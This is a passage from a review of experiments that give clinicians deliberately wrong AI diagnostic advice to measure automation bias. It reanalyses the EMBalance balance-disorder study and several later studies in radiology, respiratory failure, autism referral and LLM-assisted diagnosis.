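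The timing of the answers suggests that the wrong recommendations did not cause most of the answers that matched them. In 31 of the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. In the other 71, the final answer matched the wrong recommendation 34 times (48%), but 26 of those answers were already in place when it appeared. Of the remaining eight, two replaced a correct answer and six were the participant's first answer. Participants with no support were wrong about 45% of the time, and borderline decisions were harder than the rest, so a follow rate of 48% is not evidence of deference.

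Correct recommendations also changed few answers. In 66 decisions, participants had chosen a wrong answer before seeing a correct recommendation, and they corrected 15 of them. The recommendations can hardly explain all of the improvement in accuracy, because much of the improvement was present before they appeared. Answers that participants settled on during the recording were right 64% of the time in this condition and 56% of the time with no support. Participants who saw only the summary were right 55% of the time at the same stage, so chance or differences between the cases may have contributed to the early improvement.

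Borderline cases also make it less clear what counts as over-reliance, because a clinician who accepts a "wrong" recommendation to transfuse may have a defensible reason. One surgeon in the study objected that many such decisions "are based on values and not data".

### How many errors each clinician sees

If a product is wrong 5% of the time, researchers need to show each clinician 60 recommendations to include three errors. In the trauma experiment, that would mean 30 cases and about an hour of work in the recommendation condition alone. Clinicians have little time to spare, so researchers usually raise the error rate instead. Mastrianni and colleagues used a rate of 25%, *Trust or Verify?* used 50%, and a mammography experiment had errors in 12 of its last 40 cases.

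Bernstein and colleagues used an error rate closer to that of real products, with 12 wrong results in 90. They cite published figures in which software misses 13% of abnormal chest X-rays and wrongly flags 11% of normal ones. Their invented system missed 9% of abnormal X-rays and wrongly flagged 18% of normal ones.

Frequent errors can teach people to distrust a system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on simple diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on complex ones. Strong and colleagues found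 studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after errors even though the system was performing within its expected range.

People have to notice the errors, though. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of bad advice persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the chatbot with the good record and 48% for the one with the bad record. A general practitioner who can't recognise a wrong diagnosis of BPPV, and is never told that it was wrong, has no reason to become more careful.

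If clinicians notice the planted errors, a high error rate will probably make them more careful than they would be with the real product. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), participants searched images for target letters while a mock model drew boxes around its guesses. As the model became more accurate, people performed better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) summarises a related finding that people depend on automation more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants.

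Applying a study's follow rate to a product with fewer errors is risky because doctors may check a more reliable product less carefully. Suppose researchers plant errors in 25% of cases and find that wrong advice raises the rate of wrong diagnoses by 25 percentage points. With the same increase, a product that is wrong 5% of the time would cause 12.5 extra wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. If doctors checked it less carefully and the increase were 40 points instead, it would cause 20.

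### Where the errors fall in the sequence

*Augmentation or erosion* reports that the mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) also kept errors out of the first ten of 60 trials, because a bad first impression could have obscured the effect of the warnings they were testing.

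A run of correct advice may preserve existing trust more than it builds new trust. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the chatbot tended to be high from the start and to fall only when participants saw evidence that it was wrong. However, they tested lay people, and clinicians may be more suspicious at the start.

Random ordering avoids giving every doctor the same first impression, but some will meet an error in their first case and others only near the end. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) tested mostly nurses on two series of cases. Their trust declined over one series and stayed fairly stable over the other. The paper suggests that the order of correct and wrong recommendations contributed to this difference, as did the cases themselves and how convincing the advice was.

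Practice cases can also affect how closely participants check the advice. *Check the box!* (2023) cites earlier research in which people who had met a system's errors during training checked its output more afterwards. Levy and colleagues gave their tutorial about the same share of errors as the main task so that participants could learn how far to trust the suggestions. Their results therefore apply to people with some experience of the system's faults, whereas a study that starts with a run of correct advice is more like the first week with a good product.

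### What participants know about the errors

Mastrianni and colleagues warned participants that the system could occasionally make mistakes but gave no error rate. Twelve participants ignored the recommendations, some because the system could be wrong and they knew nothing about its training.

Vicente and Matute tested different wordings of information about an AI's accuracy on 175 students, who classified tissue samples for an invented disease. The simulated AI was always wrong about one type of sample. Students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of those samples while using it. The error rate was 20% among students who had read that 80% were correct, and 29% among those given no figure. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the assisted trials. The students given no figure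 later estimated the system's error rate most accurately, so having a sense of how often it failed had not kept them from following its wrong advice. In another experiment, students given a general warning still made more errors with the AI than students who worked alone.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found weak and mixed evidence for general warnings. In one study they reviewed, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave physicians the model's benchmark accuracy and a colour-coded reliability rating for each case. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points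 higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians without them. A brief general warning therefore probably distorts the follow rate less than a warning about particular cases.

### Concealment, debriefing and the use of vignettes

Researchers can't reveal which suggestions are wrong without ruining the experiment, but they can tell participants that they are withholding something. The consent form used by Jones and colleagues stated that the study required some deception and promised a full explanation afterwards. Bernstein and colleagues concealed more, falsely telling the radiologists that the study was evaluating several AI programs and would compare each radiologist's performance with that of their colleagues. They explained the deception at the end. One of the six radiologists had not fully believed the story, and the researchers left that person out of the analysis.

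Public registration can also reveal a trial's purpose to participants. The entry for *Trust or Verify?* put the number of flawed cases in a field marked as hidden, but its public title includes the words "automation bias", so a doctor who looked up the trial could have guessed what it was testing.

Debriefing should also correct anything false that participants have learned. In earlier work by Vicente and Matute, people kept making a biased system's mistakes after they had stopped using it. Their newer experiments used an invented disease, partly as an ethical precaution. When a study uses real diseases, researchers need to tell participants the right diagnoses as well as that some of the advice was wrong.

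Giving a doctor wrong advice about a real patient could harm that patient. If the software labelled a stroke as BPPV and the doctor believed it, treatment could come too late. A vignette based on a past case avoids this danger, and the researchers may already know the outcome. But Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that their radiologists faced none of the legal, financial or psychological consequences of a real mistake. In a vignette about dizziness, the researchers also have to describe the eye movements in words. A doctor who would have misread them at the bedside is therefore given the correct finding, and is more likely to reject the wrong advice than in practice.

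## An observed laboratory study with balance disorder cases

Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) ran an early experiment on explanations and wrong advice as part of the EMBalance project, which was developing decision support for primary care doctors with dizzy patients. In *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance*, they watched clinicians diagnose fictional patients with a prototype that was wrong about half of them. They wanted to know how explanations affect clinicians' trust in a system and their reliance on it, and what else clinicians need to judge its suggestions. The results cover only seven people, so the counts are weak evidence, but the researchers also recorded what the participants said while deciding.

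### The prototype and the participants

The researchers had made up the prototype's diagnoses and explanations, but participants believed that software was producing them, a design known as a "Wizard of Oz" study. The researchers told participants that the suggestions might not always be correct. Their only explanation of how the system reached a diagnosis was that it had a database.

The participants had all completed clinical training in general medicine and had examined and diagnosed patients, with an average of 6.5 years' experience. None specialised in balance disorders, so they were the kind of clinician the project hoped to help, and they had limited knowledge for recognising a wrong diagnosis. The paper is inconsistent about the number of participants. It describes eight people, seven primary care practitioners and one nurse practitioner, but counts five men and two women and reports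 results for seven people.

Each session lasted about an hour and a half. The participant first rated their trust in the system on a seven-point scale. For each vignette, they received the patient's details on separate pieces of paper, much as facts emerge one by one in a consultation, and typed them into the prototype. It then displayed a single diagnosis, which the participant accepted or rejected while thinking aloud. At the end, the participant rated their trust again and was interviewed.

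In this study, a decision about a planted error counted as "right" if the participant rejected the diagnosis. Participants did not have to supply a better one.

### Eight patients and four planted errors

| Patient | Suggested diagnosis | Confidence shown | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 30, vertigo on standing up quickly | Vestibular neuritis | 24% | Wrong |
| Woman, 42, vertigo triggered by diet | Vestibular migraine | 26% | Correct |
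| Man, 82, falls, hearing loss and vertigo | Age-related imbalance | 28% | Wrong |
| Man, 51, falls, vertigo on sitting up | BPPV (anterior canal) | 78% | Correct |
| Woman, 64, spontaneous vertigo, fluctuating hearing loss | Ménière's disease | 19% | Correct |
| Woman, 43, vertigo on rolling over in bed | BPPV (horizontal canal) | 84% | Correct |
| Woman, 22, falls, tinnitus and vomiting | Vestibular schwannoma | 81% | Wrong |
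| Man, 58, vertigo on rolling over in bed | Vertebrobasilar ischaemia | 77% | Wrong |

The researchers chose wrong diagnoses that shared some symptoms or test results with the right one, so that participants could not dismiss them at a glance. Some of these errors still look easier to spot than others. The 58-year-old man's vertigo comes on when he rolls over in bed, and three tests produced nystagmus in certain positions. That sounds much more like BPPV than vertebrobasilar ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the back of the brain. For the 82-year-old, it is hard to tell from the vignette why age-related imbalance is wrong. The paper doesn't give the right diagnosis for any of the four, so a reader can't check how reasonable it was to accept the wrong ones.

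The confidence percentages were unrelated to accuracy. The researchers showed half the suggestions with a confidence below 30% and half with one above 75%, and two of the four suggestions in each half were wrong. In a well-calibrated system, diagnoses shown at 81% would be right about four times in five. Here high-confidence suggestions were as likely to be wrong as low-confidence ones, so any effect of the percentage on acceptance would come from the displayed number alone and not from a difference in accuracy.

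The researchers also varied which facts the prototype gave as its reasons. Four participants saw a full explanation ("Comprehensive" in the paper), which covered the patient's history, symptoms and examinations. Three saw a partial explanation ("Selective"), which covered only examination results. Each participant saw the same type throughout, because the researchers thought switching would make the prototype seem unpredictable. They divided the participants so that the two groups reported similar levels of knowledge about balance disorders.

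One example is the 22-year-old woman, a student who drinks 65 units of alcohol a week and has had falls, tinnitus (ringing in the ears) and vomiting. She takes small steps in the walking test, and three tests for BPPV are normal. After the participant enters this information, the prototype suggests a vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour on the balance nerve, with 81% certainty. The full explanation lists her drinking, symptoms and test results as the basis for the diagnosis. Tinnitus fits a schwannoma, but her drinking could explain the falls and vomiting without a tumour. The partial explanation omits the tinnitus and the alcohol, leaving one abnormal walking test and some normal results, which are weak evidence for a tumour.

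Participants in both groups had entered the same facts a few minutes earlier, so the full explanation could remind them of those facts but added no new information about the patient. It could also change their idea of how the system worked, but that idea was bound to be wrong because no system was computing anything.

### How often the participants accepted the suggestions

Participants C01 to C04 saw full explanations, and S01 to S03 saw partial ones. C03 completed only four vignettes, three of them with planted errors.

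| Participant | Correct suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C01 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| C02 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 5 of 8 |
| C03 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| C04 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| **Full explanations** | **12 of 13** | **11 of 15** | **16 of 28** |
| S01 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| S02 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| S03 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
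| **Partial explanations** | **9 of 12** | **7 of 12** | **14 of 24** |

Together, the participants accepted 21 of 25 correct suggestions (84%). They also accepted 18 of 27 deliberately wrong ones (67%), even though the researchers had warned them to expect some errors.

The group with full explanations followed 92% of correct suggestions and 73% of wrong ones, compared with 75% and 58% in the group with partial explanations. The share of right decisions was almost identical, at 57% with full explanations and 58% with partial ones. According to the paper's text, both groups decided wrongly in more than half of cases, but its table shows 12 wrong decisions out of 28 and 10 out of 24, or 22 out of 52 altogether. The rows in the table add up, so the error is probably in the text.

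Bussone and colleagues conclude that full explanations promoted over-reliance and partial ones promoted under-reliance. Participants given full explanations followed correct suggestions at a rate 17 percentage points higher than those given partial ones, and wrong suggestions at a rate 15 points higher. On the face of it, the fuller list seems to have made participants readier to accept whatever the prototype suggested without helping them judge whether it was correct.

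### Whether the counts show that fuller explanations persuade

The researchers ran no statistical tests because the sample was small. The calculations that follow use their published counts but are not in their paper.

The main evidence for persuasion is the difference between accepting 11 of 15 wrong suggestions and accepting 7 of 12. Fisher's exact test, which suits small tables of counts, gives a p-value of about 0.45. This means that if the type of explanation made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 45% of the time. For correct suggestions, the p-value is about 0.32. Both p-values are too favourable to the paper's reading, because the test treats every decision as independent and these decisions came from only seven people.

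These participants differed greatly from one another. Three accepted every suggestion they saw, two with full explanations (C03 and C04) and one with partial explanations (S01). They might have accepted anything a medical computer displayed. Among the other four, those with full explanations accepted four of eight wrong suggestions and those with partial explanations accepted three of eight. Leaving out only C03, who saw an unusual share of errors, also reduces the gap to one decision, with 8 of 12 wrong suggestions accepted in the full-explanation group and 7 of 12 in the partial-explanation group.

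Another way to allow for these differences is to weight each participant equally by averaging their individual follow rates for wrong suggestions, which gives 75% for the full group and 58% for the partial group. Seven people can be divided into a group of four and a group of three in 35 ways. If each person had behaved the same regardless of the explanation, 13 of those divisions would have shown a gap at least as large in the same direction.

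The evidence on discrimination is just as fragile. The follow rates give a d′ of about 0.80 with full explanations and 0.46 with partial ones, but if the full group had rejected one more correct suggestion, its d′ would have been about 0.40. The difference is therefore weak evidence that the longer list helped participants tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. The claim about under-reliance depends on three rejected correct suggestions, two of which S03 rejected.

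A study of seven people could easily miss a large effect of the explanations. The counts are compatible with strong persuasion, no persuasion, or even a small effect in the opposite direction.

The study also had no unaided baseline, so participants might have made some of the 18 accepted errors without the AI's advice, such as diagnosing vestibular neuritis in the 30-year-old with vertigo and tinnitus. This would matter less for comparing the two groups if they were alike, but there is little reason to assume they were, because they had only four and three people and were matched only on self-rated knowledge.

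No participant used the prototype without an explanation. Bussone and colleagues nevertheless argue that leaving explanations out is not a viable option, since partial ones already led to under-reliance and having none might make it worse. This doesn't follow, because the partial explanation listed only examination results, which gave participants the impression that the system had ignored the patient's history, and a bare diagnosis might not have done so.

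Later studies have made the missing comparison between advice with and without explanations. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students on chest X-rays and found that written explanations increased over-reliance. In a review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) describe a study of 41 practitioners who were more inclined to accept recommendations with explanations but were no better at spotting the wrong ones.

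Explanations can also reduce over-reliance. In the maze experiments with 731 people reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), they did so when they made the answer much easier to check. The EMBalance prototype's explanations listed facts that the clinician had just typed in. Such a list doesn't make a diagnosis much easier to check, so by this reasoning the explanations were unlikely to reduce over-reliance.

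### The effect of the confidence percentage

Participants accepted 21 of 26 high-confidence suggestions and 18 of 26 low-confidence ones. Every participant saw both kinds, so differences between people can't explain this gap, though they might explain the gap between the two groups. The difference is still small (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.52). Two participants, C01 and S03, each accepted three high-confidence suggestions and one low-confidence one. C02 accepted one more low-confidence suggestion than high-confidence ones, and the other four accepted equal numbers of each.

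The paper describes this as a slight effect that led participants to over-rely on the AI. But its table doesn't show how many of the accepted high-confidence suggestions were wrong, so the three extra acceptances could have been good decisions.

The percentages may have had so little influence because some participants didn't understand them. In the interviews, four participants made remarks showing that they did not know what the figure meant. S03, shown Ménière's disease with a certainty of 19%, wondered whether this was the chance that the diagnosis was correct. Only one participant, C04, named the system's confidence as an important reason for trusting it. A percentage that clinicians understood might be more persuasive, so the small effect here doesn't show that displaying confidence is harmless.

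### What thinking aloud adds

The participants' remarks give some evidence of why they accepted wrong suggestions. C02 accepted one, saying "I guess this thing knows more than me". C04 said of another, "I would never have thought it would be this", and reconsidered because the software had suggested it. Bussone and colleagues present both as cases of clinicians setting aside their own ideas to agree with a wrong suggestion. This is deference in the strict sense, and the remarks partly make up for the missing baseline for these decisions.

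In another comment, C04 was puzzled that the suggestions they would agree with had the lowest certainty, while a completely unexpected diagnosis had a high one. This mismatch between the prototype's confidence and C04's own clinical judgement was a sensible reason to doubt the prototype, yet C04 accepted all eight suggestions.

These remarks show that some deference happened, but not how much. The paper doesn't report how many of the 18 accepted errors followed such a remark, and the researchers didn't ask participants for their own diagnosis before showing them the prototype's. Thinking aloud in front of a researcher may also have changed how carefully participants checked the suggestions.

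### Why full explanations convinced some participants

Bussone and colleagues identify three reasons why participants found the full explanations convincing. Some participants took the list as a sign that the system drew on detailed, up-to-date medical knowledge. C04 called it proof that the system was "matching the information with digital medical knowledge" and described an algorithm that was up to date with the latest research. Others thought that the system could pick out the most important facts, and C02 called the list "the salient features". Third, the system seemed to reason as a doctor would. C03 said that it appeared to follow "the same system of decision-making that we use".

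All of these beliefs were false. The prototype had no algorithm that matched patients to research, and the full explanation listed all of the patient's details rather than selecting the important ones. C02 saw this list and inferred that the details had been selected for their importance. The same list would have made a wrong diagnosis look equally well supported.

C01 saw the same kind of list for a patient with suspected vestibular migraine and complained that "it just tells me what I know already" and that it did not explain how the system had reached its conclusion. C01 accepted only one of four planted errors, while the three participants who praised the explanations accepted 10 of 11. These results are equally consistent with the explanations persuading those three and with people who are inclined to trust software also finding its explanations convincing.

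The trust ratings have the same ambiguity. Three of the four participants with full explanations trusted the system more after using it than before, compared with one of the three with partial explanations. The paper describes a strong relationship between trust and reliance, but seven people are too few to establish one. Even if the relationship is real, the ratings can't show whether trust led participants to accept suggestions or whether accepting plausible suggestions increased their trust.

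### Why partial explanations lowered trust

Participants who saw partial explanations concluded that the system had looked only at examinations. S03, who relied more on the patient's own story, said of the list, "It only says exams, so it does lower my confidence". S02 thought the system had missed relevant clinical details and said "it's not thinking along the same lines that I am". Both had typed the history and symptoms into the prototype themselves, but the explanation did not indicate that the system had used this information.

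S02 and S03 both doubted the system, with different results. S02 rejected three of the four planted errors and only one correct suggestion, and no participant did better. S03 rejected two planted errors and two correct suggestions, so scepticism did not help S03 tell them apart. S01 saw the same partial explanations and accepted every suggestion. If the system had been real and had used the full history, S02 and S03 would have distrusted it for a false reason, but S02 would still have made better decisions than most of the others.

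A partial explanation may therefore reduce over-reliance by making a system look worse than it is. That would be a poor basis for design, because it also lowers trust in correct suggestions, and the effect would probably fade once clinicians learned that the system did take the history into account.

### What the clinicians asked for

The researchers also asked what information would have helped. They sorted the answers from both groups into four kinds.

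Participants wanted to know what the confidence percentage meant and where it came from, especially when it was low or surprising. C02 reasonably asked why the certainty was so low if this was the only diagnosis the system had come up with. If Ménière's disease has a 19% chance of being correct, the other 81% must belong to diagnoses the prototype did not display. Bussone and colleagues recommend defining the figure, showing how the system derived it, and giving one for every diagnosis under consideration. The finished EMBalance system, which Bamiou, Kikidis and colleagues (2021) tested with real patients in *Diagnostic accuracy and usability of the EMBalance decision support system*, listed possible diagnoses as high, medium or low probability.

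Four participants asked for a description of the suggested disorder, with its risk factors and symptoms or a summary of a typical patient. A non-specialist may not remember these well enough to compare them with the patient. S01 only vaguely recalled that with a vestibular schwannoma "you tend to get it on one side", and did not know which side the patient's symptoms were on. The vignette gives no side for the student's tinnitus. A short description of the tumour might have prompted S01 to ask, but S01 accepted the diagnosis, along with the other seven.

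Four participants wanted more detailed reasons. Two of them asked for the medical link between the findings and the diagnosis. C01's example was an explanation that twisting eye movements in the Dix-Hallpike test suggest loose particles in the ear's balance canals. Three asked how much weight each finding carried. Participants also wanted the evidence against a diagnosis, and S02 said that "in medicine it's not just the positives, it's the negatives" that doctors look for.

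Finally, participants asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of alternatives with the reasons for keeping or excluding each. They wanted one for about a quarter of the suggestions, often when they were unsure of the diagnosis themselves. C01 said, "Lots of things match lots of disease profiles".

These requests would probably have different effects when the advice is wrong. C01 wanted the system to explain the significance of positive findings and expected this to make them "more willing to accept it". But a system can explain why findings support a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one, particularly when the two share symptoms. Evidence against the suggestion and a list of alternatives are more promising, because they could give a clinician a reason to reject it. For the 58-year-old man, such a display might have included the point that vertigo on rolling over in bed counts against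 a shortage of blood to the brain, and listed BPPV next. The full explanation included the rolling over only as further support for the wrong diagnosis.

This advantage depends on whether the system can identify evidence against its own answer. If it misses BPPV altogether, its alternatives could still reassure the doctor that the list is complete.

Later research supports parts of the wish list, though mostly through clinicians' opinions. In *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 22 psychiatry clinicians compared two systems that interpret data on patients' sleep, activity and phone use. They gave higher ratings to the system that kept separate interpretations visible, both for showing alternatives and for giving them grounds to challenge its conclusions. These were ratings of the display, so they don't show that the clinicians would have rejected more wrong conclusions.

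How a system presents the alternatives also matters. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, asked eight epilepsy physicians to explain their diagnoses of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The physicians often did so by ruling out other diagnoses. Yet they gave low scores to computer-generated explanations that did the same, and preferred simpler ones that named two findings in favour of the diagnosis. In interviews, they objected that the explanations followed the same pattern in every case and gave no information about their reliability or the uncertainty of the prediction.

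Clinicians may also want less explanation as they get used to a system. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. The interviewees valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations and thought they mattered less once users had experience with a tool. The EMBalance participants had known their prototype for an hour and a half and were diagnosing disorders they seldom saw, conditions in which clinicians are likely to ask for the most explanation.

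## Experiments that compare wrong advice with correct advice or none

Bussone and colleagues counted how often clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis, but without a comparison the count doesn't measure how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy. Later experiments compare clinicians who receive wrong advice with those who receive correct advice or none, and these two comparisons measure different effects.

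In the invented example used earlier, doctors working alone make the right diagnosis in 60% of cases. With correct suggestions they reach 70%, and with planted errors they fall to 42%. A study that compared only correct with wrong suggestions would report a drop of 28 percentage points, but the wrong suggestions did only 18 points of damage. The other ten points are help that the doctors would have had from a correct suggestion:

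drop from correct to wrong advice = gain from correct advice + loss from wrong advice

Only an unaided baseline can split the drop into these two parts.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known drop of this kind. In the experiment, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for breast images that guides the patient's further care. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. The group sizes come from the publisher's press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (RSNA, 2023).

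| Experience | Radiologists | With correct suggestions | With wrong suggestions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment had no unaided readings, so it can't show whether wrong suggestions did much more damage to beginners. With correct suggestions, the three groups performed almost equally well. If experience normally improves the reading of mammograms, the correct suggestions may have lifted the beginners to the experts' level. If, for illustration, beginners working alone would have been right 55% of the time and experts 75%, wrong suggestions would have lowered the beginners'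 accuracy by 35 points and the experts' by 30. Beginners' accuracy would still have dropped more than experts' between correct and wrong suggestions, but mostly because beginners lost more help when the suggestions were wrong.

The inexperienced radiologists' 80% error rate does not show how often they followed the wrong advice, because the scale has several categories and a radiologist could reject the suggestion but choose another wrong one. The study's measure of bias is better evidence that inexperienced readers were more easily swayed than experienced ones when the suggested category was too high. In these cases they averaged 4.0 on the measure, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

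Two smaller imaging studies include the missing baseline, which is how readers perform without AI. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. The whole 32-point fall counts as harm from the AI because the readers had done better on the same cases alone. The AI's only error in these cases was failing to mark a cancer, and the readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. As in most such studies, the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

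*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested the opposite error with nine readers and 20 brain scans. On some scans, the AI marked harmless variations in the arteries as aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. This is more direct evidence than the mammography experiment that experience protects against wrong advice, because the three groups performed almost identically without the AI. But with only nine readers, one unusually credulous beginner could account for a good part of the result.

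### Hiding the predictions that are likely to be wrong

A system could limit any harm from wrong advice by withholding advice that is likely to be wrong, which engineers call selective prediction. They usually evaluate it by simulation, assuming that when the system gives no advice, clinicians decide as they would without the system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 American clinicians who treat hospital patients.

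The vignettes came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient may have any combination of them. Each cause has its own standard treatment, so the clinicians made three yes-or-no decisions per patient, on antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the true causes.

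The advice came from a working model that scored each cause from 0 to 100. From its 135 predictions, the researchers picked out 28 on which it was nearly always wrong. They did not plant these errors. Every clinician first treated three patients without the AI, then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the 28 wrong predictions. Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

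| Decisions on the 28 bad predictions | Alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points and left them hardly able to tell who needed treatment. Working alone, they gave a treatment to 69% of the patients who needed it and 40% of those who didn't. With the wrong predictions on screen, they gave it to 59% and 55%.

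Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its unaided level, but missed treatment stayed 11 points above its own. In respiratory failure, missed treatment may be the worse error, since a patient with untreated pneumonia is generally in more danger than one who gets unneeded antibiotics.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that a missing prediction didn't mean this. Or they may have focused mainly on the predictions that were shown. A clinician who reads that heart failure is likely, and reads nothing about pneumonia, may prescribe the diuretic without giving much thought to antibiotics.

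Both explanations are plausible, but they also predict less unneeded treatment than clinicians give alone, because a clinician who forgets about pneumonia also forgets it in patients who don't have it. The study found no such fall (41% against 40%), though its estimates are too imprecise to rule one out, with a range of 19% to 68% for the group whose predictions were withheld. Fatigue may also have contributed, since everyone did the unaided cases first.

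Missed treatment rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice and by two points among the 78 who had. Clinicians might learn through experience what it means when a tool gives no advice. However, the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small for the researchers to test the difference statistically.

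The experiment also shows that "no advice" can mean either that the system withholds its prediction or that clinicians work without the system altogether. If the researchers had used the withheld predictions as their baseline, they would have estimated the harm from wrong advice at five points instead of 12. An unaided baseline requires clinicians who don't use the system at all.

### Experience in a small study of autism referrals

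In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied decisions made with no suggestion, a correct one and a wrong one. Their software underlines sentences in a child's records that match the official criteria for autism, counts the matches and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and medical students each read the records of four real children, two with the software and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the eight children in the study, the software's own suggestion was wrong.

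| Right decisions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training not completed | 13 of 20 | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Medical training completed | 15 of 22 | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

Trainees fell from 69% with correct suggestions to 0% with wrong ones, while trained clinicians rose from 56% to 67%. The interaction between training and correctness was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Leroy and colleagues conclude that expertise suppresses automation bias but makes clinicians too attached to their own view.

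The counts are too small to support that conclusion. The right-hand column contains ten decisions, and a Fisher's exact test on them alone gives a p-value of about 0.08. Six of the ten concern one child, called River in the study, whose records still contained a sentence stating that River had autism, which the researchers had meant to remove. The software suggested that River did not have autism. Two of the six participants who saw this suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who read the records without it. Among trained clinicians alone, two of four were right about River with the wrong suggestion and neither of two without it, but these numbers are too small to show that wrong advice helps experts.

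Participants could also move a slider that made the software stricter or more lenient. This could change its suggestion, so some participants in the right-hand column may have seen a different answer by the time they decided. The study scored referrals against an expert's diagnosis, but a careful paediatrician may want an evaluation for a child who turns out not to have autism.

### Flawed advice for physicians trained in AI

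In all of these studies, the system showed clinicians its output without being asked. Clinicians with a chatbot usually choose whether to consult it, and some have been taught about its weaknesses. A randomised trial in Pakistan, led by Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences, tested whether wrong advice still impairs diagnosis under these conditions. The trial is registered as *Trust or Verify?*, and its results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

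All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes, using ordinary reference sources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes. The researchers intended the errors to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

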